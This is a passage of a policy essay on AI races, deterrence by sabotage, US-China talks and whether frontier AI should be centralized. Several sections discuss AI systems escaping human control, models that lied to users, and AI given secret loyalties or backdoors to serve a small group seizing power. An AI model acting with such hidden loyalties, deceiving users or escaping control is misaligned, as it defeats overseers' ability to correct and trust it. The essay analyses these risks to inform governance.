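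Now suppose that mutual racing is worth 0 to both countries, perhaps because two hurried projects would probably produce a system that nobody controls. A country still does better to race if its rival holds back (4 rather than 3), but it now does better to hold back if its rival races (1 rather than 0). If the rival races with probability *p*, racing is worth 4 − 4*p* on average and holding back is worth 3 − 2*p*, so racing is better only if *p* is below one half. Each government therefore has a reason to announce a huge national project just to scare its rival into giving up, but if both try this, both get 0.

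Suppose the lone racer's payoff also falls from 4 to 2. Holding back now beats racing by 3 to 2 if the other country holds back, and by 1 to 0 if it races. Because holding back is always the better choice, neither country needs a treaty to make it do so.

If a country racing alone gets 2, and each country still gets 2 when both race, then each prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. The outcome then depends on whether they trust each other. Inspections would be most valuable in this version, because each side would keep its promise if it were confident that the other would too.

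Policy disagreements are largely about which of these payoffs are real. Trump has likened fears of catastrophe to "hoaxes" and thinks the leader gains by staying ahead, which fits the original table. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a country that let AI research run itself at full speed would probably lose control of it. That would lower the payoff from racing, whether one country races or both do. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues contrast that limit with the double-digit risks that officials might accept in an AI race.

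The collection by Kreps and colleagues contains opposite views on mutual racing. Miles Brundage argues that competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems improve. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long, uncertain period in which states misjudge each other's progress, so a faster and more open race might be safer. But openness is hard to count on, since competitors have good reasons to hide what they are doing. If Fearon is right about nuclear deterrence, being second is also less bad than the table suggests, and winning is worth less.

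In the game, each country is a single player, but American companies race each other as well as China. A government that can't stop its own companies can't credibly promise another government that they will hold back. People who want mutual restraint therefore also have a reason to give the state power over training, though a licensing law might do this without a takeover.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

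Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterring countries from racing alone to build superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any that try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it might use the system to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it is finished. If every major power expects this, none will make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in roughly this position.

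For the threat to work, each state must be able to see what its rivals are doing, through spies, satellites or agreed access to datacentres, and to tell ordinary development from a bid for dominance. It must also be able to damage a project in time. Its options range from covert operations that degrade a training run to physical attacks on datacentres.

States would also have to explain in advance what would trigger each response, so that a rival could stop before provoking an attack and wouldn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. They should build datacentres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people.

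The scheme would give intelligence agencies a great deal to do, but it is an argument against a government-led bid for superintelligence, because it calls for rivals to sabotage such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject a voluntary pause. They argue that armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and that nobody could verify whether the other side had stopped.

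Verification is a problem for deterrence too. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, stresses that such a regime works only if states can monitor progress and interrupt it early enough. Satellite images can show a datacentre but not what its chips are computing. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Supporters of deterrence could answer that a state can sabotage a project on suspicion, whereas a treaty requires proof. But a state that acts on suspicion will sometimes attack a harmless project.

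It is also hard to say when a state should resort to sabotage. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, but sabotage has to happen before the dangerous system exists. The Cairo Review notes that the point at which AI starts to improve itself has no clear definition and won't arrive in a single moment, as the first atomic test did. A state may therefore act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over a commercial product if it acts early. Wildeford also doubts that the nuclear model applies to AI in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

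Mueller raises the problem of attribution. A missile strike on a datacentre would be obvious, but a cyber attack or an assassination might not be, and a state can't easily deter attackers it can't identify. A threatened country could also hide its datacentres, harden them or build spares. This would protect it from sabotage but make it harder for rivals to see and stop a real bid for dominance.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even without a formal scheme, so it is better to add measures that make the threats predictable. This is a good answer to the objection that the proposal would create a new danger, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

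The historical record is mixed. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities, shows that states do carry out sabotage, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

### How the Chinese state deals with its AI companies

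Beijing steers Chinese AI companies without owning them, and it wants them to stay productive. The Cairo Review cites a 2025 law that reaffirmed the importance of private firms to the economy, and official plans that emphasize better pay for researchers, easier movement between companies and institutes, and access to computing power. Some Americans nevertheless assume that the Chinese state effectively owns these companies, and that the United States must therefore take similar control to keep up.

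The Chinese state increasingly controls AI companies by supplying what they need. The agency that oversees state-owned enterprises has pushed them to invest in computing power and support open-source AI. China's latest five-year plan provides for government purchases of computing services, evaluations of models and national monitoring of computing resources. A company can therefore depend on the state as supplier, customer and examiner. Washington also has some influence over the supply of computing power. AsiaOne reports that Nvidia's H200 was the best American AI chip China could buy under licence in November 2026, but Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few while the country built up its own industry.

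Chinese policy on military AI gives the state the final say, and a company there would have little chance of refusing military uses as Anthropic did. Yet The Cairo Review found no evidence that Chinese AI companies were deeply involved in military work, whereas Anthropic had placed engineers inside the NSA. The lack of evidence is only slightly reassuring, because China is so secretive that such evidence would be hard to find.

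The same essay predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures if a company became indispensable but resisted guidance, or if a model caused a serious cyber, biological or political incident. A war over Taiwan, or proof that an American company had crossed a dangerous threshold first, could have the same effect. Even then, Beijing would probably begin with tighter licensing, more party officials inside companies and compulsory access to models. China has avoided nationalizing its AI companies, so the United States would not be matching China by nationalizing its own.

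### How American safety policy looks from Beijing

Measures that Americans describe as safety precautions can look to the Chinese government like preparations for conflict. The Cairo Review directs this criticism mainly at Anthropic, which it accuses of conflating the claim that advanced AI needs strong safeguards with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. The more dangerous a company says AI is, the stronger the case for keeping it from China, and the more reason China has to see the company as part of an American national-security project. China may then pull its own companies closer to the state, which confirms American suspicions.

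Beijing might point to signs such as the former NSA director on OpenAI's board, the use of the Defense Production Act on AI companies, and executives who compare AI to nuclear weapons. According to the essay, Chinese analysts already interpret Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override its security demands. On this reading, the June 2026 order against Fable 5 was further confirmation, regardless of what officials thought about the model's safety.

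The essay is more convincing about how Beijing might see things than about how much American rhetoric matters. China had economic and military reasons to build advanced AI regardless of that rhetoric. If the reports that the NSA used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks are right, some of China's suspicions are also correct, and softer language from AI executives wouldn't remove them.

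The Cairo Review would rather the two governments discuss a short list of shared dangers, such as stolen model weights, biological weapons and cyber attacks by non-state groups. It welcomes a suggestion by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, for an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency that could include China. Such a body would let Beijing check whether American safety rules were really about safety, but it would face the verification problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe.

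### The case against AI sovereignty

Many governments besides those of the United States and China want more control over the AI they depend on. In the Lawfare essay *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, Frazier (2025) defines AI sovereignty as domestic control over the data, computing power, talent and energy that AI requires. In the strong form, a country supplies all of these itself. In the weak form, trusted allies can supply some of them, which leaves room for shared projects.

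Frazier thinks the spread of the strong form would be bad for nearly everyone. When governments treat AI as a security matter, they steer development towards approved institutions whose staff hold clearances. The enormous cost of chips and datacentres also favours large organizations with state support. Military uses then attract money and researchers that might have gone to medicine or education. Fear of an arms race also leads countries to stop cooperating, which causes the arms race.

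His main American example was a rule from the last days of the Biden administration. It gave 18 countries almost unrestricted access to American AI chips, capped sales to most of the world and all but banned sales to about 25 adversaries. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, but other governments had already learned from it that American supply was conditional. The 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was a harsher lesson because it also cut off users in allied countries.

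Frazier's case is weak here because strong sovereignty may be bad for the world but sensible for a single country whose supplier has just cut it off. This is the same trap as in the first version of the game. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more of its advanced chips at home for a similar reason, since so much production is in Taiwan.

Frazier also fears that sovereignty would starve open-source AI, but American controls may be helping open-source AI in China. The Cairo Review argues that foreign users may turn to Chinese models with published weights because Washington can't switch them off.

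As a remedy, Frazier suggests that governments put a fixed share of their military AI budgets, perhaps 5%, into independent funds for health, education and other public purposes. A country could do this alone without giving up any control, though the other 95% would still go to the military. His more ambitious proposal is for countries to agree to share AI technology by default and to justify withholding it. Partners that accepted more inspection would get access to more advanced systems. This might weaken the incentives to race, but governments would have to rely on each other after recent experience has taught them not to.

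### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued the talks would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. The first dialogue on AI took place within the two countries' trade negotiations, Global Times reported on 24 September in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

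When Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, the US and China established a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Its next exchange was due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House announcement didn't define an incident. Both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

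Trump didn't want to go much further. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he told reporters on 26 September. Three days later he said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported dialogue but rejected any "globalist scheme of control".

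Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global regulation. The Chinese foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on superintelligence, but its account describes no agreed safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

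The next day Bessent said, more specifically, that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so this would extend the principle to other major operations. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions only Xi's general call for human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

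Nothing the two countries have announced limits how fast they can build AI systems. The incident channel could stop a misunderstanding from becoming a crisis, which would reduce one of the dangers of racing without making either country more likely to slow down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in datacentres abroad. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

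## One government-led project or several competing companies

The United States and China have no agreement that would slow AI development in either country, but the United States could still change how it organizes its own. A centralized project would merge American frontier AI development into one government-directed effort. Supporters think this would protect the technology from spies and put it under the control of elected leaders. Opponents mostly fear that nobody in the country would be strong enough to expose or restrain whoever ran the project.

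### Aschenbrenner's case for a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay about superintelligence, in June 2024. Its chapter *IV. The Project* became the best-known argument for centralization. He predicts that the government will take charge by 2027 or 2028, and he thinks it should. OpenAI had fired him earlier that year, allegedly for leaking information, after he criticized its security in an internal memo. He also invests in AI, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

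Aschenbrenner thinks the danger of theft alone would justify a government project. He doubts that a private company could protect the weights of a superintelligence if they became the main target of Chinese intelligence. American intelligence agencies would have to vet and monitor the researchers, who would work in secure rooms and be less free to leave. The government would also have to defend the datacentres.

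Aschenbrenner also doesn't want a chief executive to command something comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. A company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and its boss wouldn't need the staff's help if AI had replaced most of them. The American military could seize power today, but laws, courts and officers who would refuse an illegal order stand in the way. He trusts those institutions more than the AI companies' own governance structures, which he says collapsed the first time they were tested.

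Decisions about safety would become much harder once AI systems did most AI research. Aschenbrenner imagines leaders considering whether to delay training the next model by three months because of ambiguous signs that it is dangerous, just as they learn that China has stolen the current one. He thinks regulators would be too slow and competing companies would struggle to agree on a delay. He isn't confident that a government project would cope, but he expects startups to do worse.

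The structure he describes resembles defence contracting more than nationalization. AI companies, cloud providers and the government would form a joint venture, which the companies would join "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials, because even the vice president didn't know about the Manhattan Project. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing did when it used technology from its bombers in the 707 airliner.

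Aschenbrenner compares a merged AI venture's relationship with the Pentagon to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. But the Pentagon can make Boeing and Lockheed compete for contracts, whereas the merged venture would be its only supplier of frontier AI.

A deeper problem with his argument about command is that officers who refuse illegal orders can restrain a government only while it needs officers. If AI would let a chief executive act without employees, it would also let a president act with fewer soldiers and officials. The state would be a more legitimate owner of superintelligence than a company, but the old restraints on the state might no longer work.

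### What a national project would inherit

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress create a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, the first of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The commission defined AGI as a system at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. It mainly wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and national priority for their supplies, rather than the state laboratory that the program's name suggests. Congress could provide both while the companies kept competing.

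*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines what a national project would need to succeed. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals, AI researchers and datacentre builders. They concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier AI company in the United States. In an earlier investigation, a researcher had told them of a running joke that his company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on all of its work.

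In November 2024, former special forces operators visited a datacentre worth about $2 billion. One estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Nobody had protected the site against such an attack, though doing so would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

Sabotage also makes theft easier. If an attacker disables the most secure datacentre during a race, the project must stop or move its model somewhere less secure. A government project would inherit these weaknesses if it used the companies' existing buildings, equipment and staff. For example, one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor servers and have privileged access to them.

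Harris and Harris want the United States to secure its laboratories before it speeds up research because, they argue, faster American progress may until then help China as much as the United States. They think a national project would need new datacentres, built far from cities and designed with intelligence agencies involved from the start.

They also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI development, because they don't believe defence alone can work. Such disruption could escalate into a wider conflict. They reply that a private company close to superintelligence would provoke sabotage anyway. But a government that openly pursued superintelligence while attacking its rival's laboratories would give that rival a much clearer reason to strike.

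The interviews are hard to assess because most of the sources are anonymous and the published version has long redactions. The repair time and the cost of the attack are individual estimates about one site. The general claim about espionage has better public evidence, such as the case of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese companies. That case shows that companies have lost secrets, but it doesn't establish that China has access to all their secrets.

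Even Harris and Harris, who strongly advocate state involvement, don't want the state to do the research. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists they asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. They would have the Department of Energy supervise security, control of the AI systems and the chain of command, while the companies built the models. Private investors would keep paying for most of the work in return for profits from products that the project could safely sell.

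### Davidson and Hadshar's comparison

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the nonprofit Forethought, compares one American project with several. They count development as centralized only if a single project does all the pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Strict licensing of several companies would not count. Critics of their conclusion sometimes have such licensing in mind when they praise centralization, so part of the disagreement is over what "centralization" means.

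Merging the companies would remove much of the domestic competitive pressure to release models before they are safe. Forethought expects the improvement to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can also race each other, and regulation could slow competing companies without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, since rivals examine each other's models and a company may publish safety research to look more responsible than the others.

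One commenter replied that several projects would be more dangerous even if they didn't race. Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of producing an AI system that escapes human control. The chance of at least one escape is 5% with one project, about 14% with three and about 26% with six. If one escaped system could cause a catastrophe that the safe systems couldn't prevent, the country should have as few projects as possible.

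Davidson answered that one good project can also make the others safer. It might find a way to make AI systems reliably safe, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes them dangerous. He thinks this benefit outweighs the added danger at current capabilities, but that the balance could reverse once AI can design weapons that threaten everyone. The commenter doubted that companies would give valuable safety methods to competitors. The companies' risks also aren't fully independent, since they use similar methods and could all make the same mistake. In that case the arithmetic exaggerates the danger of adding another company, but the extra company is also less likely to find the mistake.

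Davidson later moved somewhat towards fewer projects, after companies released models that lied to users, and customers adopted them anyway. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were better than six.

Merging American AI companies into one government-led project would pool their computing power, which might lengthen the country's lead over China and give it time to pause before building something dangerous. But China could respond by merging its own companies or by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy might also slow the American project. And a government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might find it politically harder to pause. Forethought concludes that the overall effect could go either way.

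Some respondents saw delay as a reason to merge, because it would leave more time for safety research. One cited nuclear fusion, which slowed down after governments concentrated their money on one large reactor design, though others blamed the slowdown on the materials then available. Davidson doesn't want a delay that also makes a project less competent. A single project would be easier to stop deliberately, since fewer people would have to agree, but this helps only if the people in charge want to stop.

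A single project would have fewer systems to guard against theft and more money to guard them. But it might also be a more attractive target, and it could become so large that it had more weak points than the companies it replaced. Davidson and Hadshar give the example of three companies with 100 employees each that become a national project with 1,000.

Merging the companies can still reduce the risk of theft. Suppose a thief has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project. With three equally advanced companies, the thief divides their effort and the chance of success against each falls to 33%, but the chance of stealing from at least one is about 70%. A commenter invented these numbers, but they illustrate why one careless company can undo the others' security work.

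Another critic argued that the comparison should be between equally capable models, because these are equally worth stealing whether a company or the government built them, so better protection should mean less theft. Davidson and Hadshar replied that China would learn from a national project how much the United States valued AGI, and would try harder to steal it. This is plausible, but the effect would be smaller if Chinese intelligence already treated the companies as top targets, as Harris and Harris believe.

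Of the harms a merger might do, Davidson and Hadshar are most confident that it would concentrate power. One project would control more resources than any single company does now and would work more closely with the government. There would be no outside competitor with the skill to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it. The public would probably get worse access to advanced AI, because the project wouldn't have to sell its best systems to keep up with competitors.

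A government could write rules against these dangers, but it could also repeal them. Competition is harder to end because companies depend on it to survive. This is the main reason Davidson and Hadshar tentatively conclude that centralization is harmful. They think its benefits for security and safety are too uncertain to outweigh the danger of dictatorship.

Forethought tentatively prefers several competing companies, and says its view could change if they proved impossible to secure or regulate, or if someone designed convincing limits on a single project. The view also depends on Forethought's estimate that the risk of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, is below 10%. Someone who puts that risk at 50% could reasonably accept more political danger in exchange for fewer projects, but only if they believed that centralization made AI safer.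 Forethought doubts that it would, because of how China would probably react.

Who is in office may matter more than any of these factors. Aschenbrenner wants a government project regardless of the administration. One commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note stopped weighing the benefits because they expected President Trump to appoint someone who wouldn't understand the dangers. Davidson and Hadshar think that how well either arrangement is run makes more difference than which one is chosen.

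### How secure the companies are

Whether security requires a merger depends on how much security is enough. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the nonprofit research organization RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts. The scale has five levels, and the top three matter most here.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of protection |
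|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups and dishonest employees | Few people with access to the weights; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

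Limits on outgoing data work because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage. If a hardware device lets only 100 kilobytes a second leave the building, copying two terabytes would take more than seven months, even for a thief who had broken through every other defence. Customers could still use the model, since text answers are very small. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and badly disrupt legitimate work.

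Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI companies, estimates in her talk *Security* that most of these companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few had started on SL4. An expert told Harris and Harris in 2025 that SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a "massive investment". SL5 would almost certainly require new datacentres. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that the research needed for SL5 could take up to five years.

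Thiergart now helps to lead a task force with members from the AI companies and government. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a company that had prepared early could then switch to it within six months. Meeting this target depends on starting now on work that takes years, such as constructing buildings and persuading chip-makers to redesign their products.

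RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national-security community. Only intelligence agencies know some of the methods that foreign agencies use, and they have powers to investigate people that a private employer lacks. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting and monitoring for staff, but leave open whether any private scheme could keep out the spies of a determined state. A company also has little commercial reason to pay for protection against an attack that would mostly harm the rest of the country.

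The experts RAND consulted disagreed most about the highest levels. Some said that Security Level 3 (SL3) measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, merging the companies' projects into one wouldn't secure the weights against those states either.

### Whether that help requires a merger

The government can give most of this help to several companies at once. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 experts, accepts that no company can resist a hostile state alone. It suggests that the government share classified warnings with the companies, help vet their staff and pay for protections that make no commercial sense. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to develop the missing technology for both government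 and industry.

RAND also describes several ways to get companies to use the protections without a merger: enforced standards, a federal programme that approves developers for government work, an industry body that certifies companies, and self-regulation with help from the state.

These proposals come from a small group of people. Sella Nevo worked on the original RAND scale, the survey and the plan for a national sprint. The survey also discloses that some of its contributors work for a company that sells AI security services. But the draft SL5 standard supports the same conclusion in more detail. It describes protections that individual companies could install, though they might need the government's help with vetting.

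Research ideas are harder to protect than model weights. A company can lock weights in one place, but RAND points out that ideas about how to build better models are scattered across code, documents, conversations and employees' memories. Merging the companies would stop researchers from carrying ideas between rivals, but it would also put every company's best ideas in one organization, where one well-placed spy could learn them all.

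A shortage of security specialists might still justify reducing the number of companies. Few people in the country can defend a datacentre against a foreign intelligence agency, and they couldn't protect dozens of developers. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the government could bring two to five projects up to SL4, and perhaps SL5. If so, security is a reason to limit frontier development to a few well-defended companies, but not to just one.

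### How a small group could use a single project to seize power

People who seize power normally need soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them might refuse or warn someone. Advanced AI could do much of the work of these soldiers and officials. Harris and Harris worry that one person at a console might eventually launch a crippling cyberattack or a mass persuasion campaign without anyone else's approval.

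The conspirators could be company executives, officials or a president. They might use systems that nobody else had, or they might give an AI system a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden tendency to favour them. For example, an adviser used across the government could slightly distort its recommendations, or a military system could contain a hidden instruction to obey a particular person. If other agencies then adopted the system, the conspirators would gain influence over those agencies without recruiting anyone.

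A leader could secretly make an AI model loyal to them under either arrangement, and Forethought notes that fierce competition might give a chief executive an excuse to skip internal checks. But rival companies would have comparable systems, which they could use to investigate a suspicious model or help the government resist. In a single project, everyone able to find the secret loyalty might work for the person who ordered it. Tight security makes this worse because it keeps the number of insiders small and gives leaders a good reason to tell outsiders nothing.

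Harris and Harris borrow some of their safeguards from the control of nuclear weapons. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently, and nobody could use a highly persuasive model alone. Overseers would talk directly to researchers, because Harris and Harris often heard that companies filter what they tell the government. But nuclear crews have few choices beyond the target and whether to launch. People can ask an AI system for almost anything, so deciding which requests need a second approval is much harder.

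*AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary government standards to protect models against hidden loyalties and backdoors, with protections matched to security levels SL4 and SL5. Security against theft isn't enough, because a dishonest insider may want to alter the weights rather than steal them. Such standards would be useful for both a merged project and separate companies, but they would work better if the inspectors didn't answer to the project's leaders.

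A more ambitious idea from the discussion of Davidson and Hadshar's note would centralize only part of the work. One tightly supervised project would do the pre-training and test for catastrophic dangers. More than five companies would then adapt the models for customers and sell access to them. The project couldn't sell products, lobby politicians or try to influence public opinion. The arrangement would end the domestic race to train ever larger models while leaving customers a choice of suppliers.

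The project would still have the most powerful models first, and it might be able to ignore the limits placed on it once it no longer needed the companies. Any safeguards would therefore have to be in place early, while others could still enforce them.

### Safety features for a government project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralize development. She asks how it could reduce the dangers if it did, and proposes seven features based on interviews with experts:

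- Rules that quickly bring warnings from technical staff to the leadership, with protection for dissenters.
- Thresholds at which work must stop, and emergency pauses that staff as well as leaders can start.
- A board of technical experts with binding authority from Congress over new training runs and wider permissions for AI systems.
- Internal auditors, and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe but isn't responsible for managing it.
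- A division that follows foreign projects and plans for crises, including stolen weights and a power grab inside the project.
- Research on ways to verify an international agreement to limit AI.
- Limits on how much authority AI systems may have when they do AI research.

Technical staff would report on a regular schedule, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever training grew by a set amount. Companies have set similar thresholds for training growth in their own policies. OpenAI's policy called for new tests after each doubling of effective computing power, which accounts for better methods as well as more chips. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's a sixfold one. The project would have to report an ability well before it became dangerous enough to require a pause, so that leaders had time to act.

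For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A researcher who disagreed with a safety decision could complain anonymously through a representative, using a separate channel, and the project would have to resolve the complaint.

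The board is the most important of these features because it could stop the project against its leaders' wishes. Its independence would depend on details such as who chose the members and whether the president could dismiss them. It would also need its own access to the models, since leaders who wanted to continue could otherwise show it only reassuring results. A plan for responding to an internal power grab would be of little use if the people carrying it out reported to the person attempting it.

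Many of the listed features would also improve a private company. Only those involving state intelligence and diplomacy clearly depend on a government project. Congress could give a board authority over private training runs without merging the companies.

### A public system alongside private ones

A government could also build its own frontier model while leaving companies free to build theirs. This is a "public option", like a public university in a country that also has private ones. *The National Security Case for Public AI*, the 2024 paper that supports utility-style rules for AI companies, also recommends that the government develop its own AI. Officials would depend less on contractors who might refuse to allow certain uses or raise their prices, and public researchers could check the companies' claims against their own experience.

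A public option would avoid the biggest danger of a merger because the companies would remain rivals. But it would add one more developer that could lose control of a model or have one stolen. It might also give the government a reason to favour its own system when writing rules for everyone else.

The usual objection to a government-led project is that the government couldn't hire the right people. Frontier researchers earn far more than civil servants, and the specialists Harris and Harris interviewed thought the government recruited and committed money too slowly. Harris and Harris found the clearance process so slow that they would rather use private background checks, even for a national-security project. Energy Department officials told them in December 2024 that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at a single site within a couple of years, but people installing gas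 turbines said three to five gigawatts was feasible.

A public laboratory needn't employ civil servants. The United States already pays universities and nonprofits to run federally funded research centres, and Harris and Harris suggest that the Energy Department could supervise a national project through a group of them. These centres have more freedom over pay, but they would still have to compete with companies offering shares worth millions of dollars. Some researchers might accept less money to work on a public mission.

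Money is at least as large an obstacle. The biggest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, an amount equal to nearly a fifth of the US government's annual discretionary spending. A public laboratory could spend much less if it accepted a model somewhat behind the best. Switzerland's public universities and national supercomputing centre took this approach with Apertus, an open model they released in September 2025. Such a model can be good enough for public services and research, but the security agencies would still rely on private companies for the most capable models.

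## A project shared among allied countries

Some people who distrust AI companies distrust a national project just as much. A company answers mainly to its shareholders, and a government that built superintelligence alone might use it against its own citizens or frighten other countries into attacking. These critics would rather have several democracies build the most capable systems together. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose member states share the cost of particle accelerators. But CERN's research has little military value, so its rules offer little help with restraining the strongest member, which is the main problem for an allied AI project.

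### Belfield's ranking

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge uses seven tests to rank three kinds of Western project to build advanced AI: one run by big technology companies, one run by a single government, and a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies.

| Test | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
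| Legitimate | Allied partnership | One government | Companies |
| Secure against theft | One government | Allied partnership | Companies |
| Safe to deploy | Allied partnership | One government | Companies |
| Avoids harmful racing | Allied partnership | Companies | One government |
| Peaceful | Allied partnership | Companies | One government |
| Hard for its owner to misuse | Allied partnership | Companies | One government |
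| Feasible | Companies | One government | Allied partnership |

"Legitimate" means that people widely accept the process as fair and that it spreads the benefits broadly. Several elected governments rank highest, followed by a single government and then companies, which would make decisions for all of humanity with little guarantee of sharing the gains.

A national project ranks last on peacefulness because other states may fear that its owner will use AI to undermine them, and may answer with threats or force. Belfield thinks they would fear an allied project less. One leader could secretly plan a surprise attack, but it would be hard to persuade several allies and companies to join one without anyone finding out.

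A national project is more secure than an allied one, because each extra country adds people who might spy. Belfield mentions Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union, though several Americans did the same.

These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and they don't show how large the gaps are. Counting first places would also be a mistake, because the allied project comes last on feasibility, and if it never happens, it will bring none of the benefits in the other six rows.

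Belfield's solution to the security problem also weakens his case on legitimacy. To reassure Washington, the partnership would put its computing clusters in the United States, under the protection of American security agencies. The US government would probably also make the final decisions, after notifying or consulting its allies. The allies could negotiate terms before joining, complain afterwards and threaten to leave, but they wouldn't have a vote. Britain and Canada accepted a similar position in the Manhattan Project. They contributed research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

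Belfield prefers to compare a shared project to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies pay part of the cost and get access according to their contribution, while the United States has priority. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

### Four institutions linked by chips

The partnership is the most ambitious of four institutions that Belfield thinks governments could build up over years or decades:

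- **Domestic regulation.** A company would notify its government before any training run above a set amount of computation, initially 10^26 operations. Later it might need approval to start training and to release the model.
- **An international AI agency.** Like the International Atomic Energy Agency, it would set common safeguards, check that countries followed them and help to spread the benefits.
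- **A Secure Chips Agreement.** Like the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would stop members from selling large quantities of the best AI chips to countries that didn't comply with the agency's safeguards.
- **The allied partnership.** It would begin with a pilot training run, then decide whether to invest in each new generation of chips.

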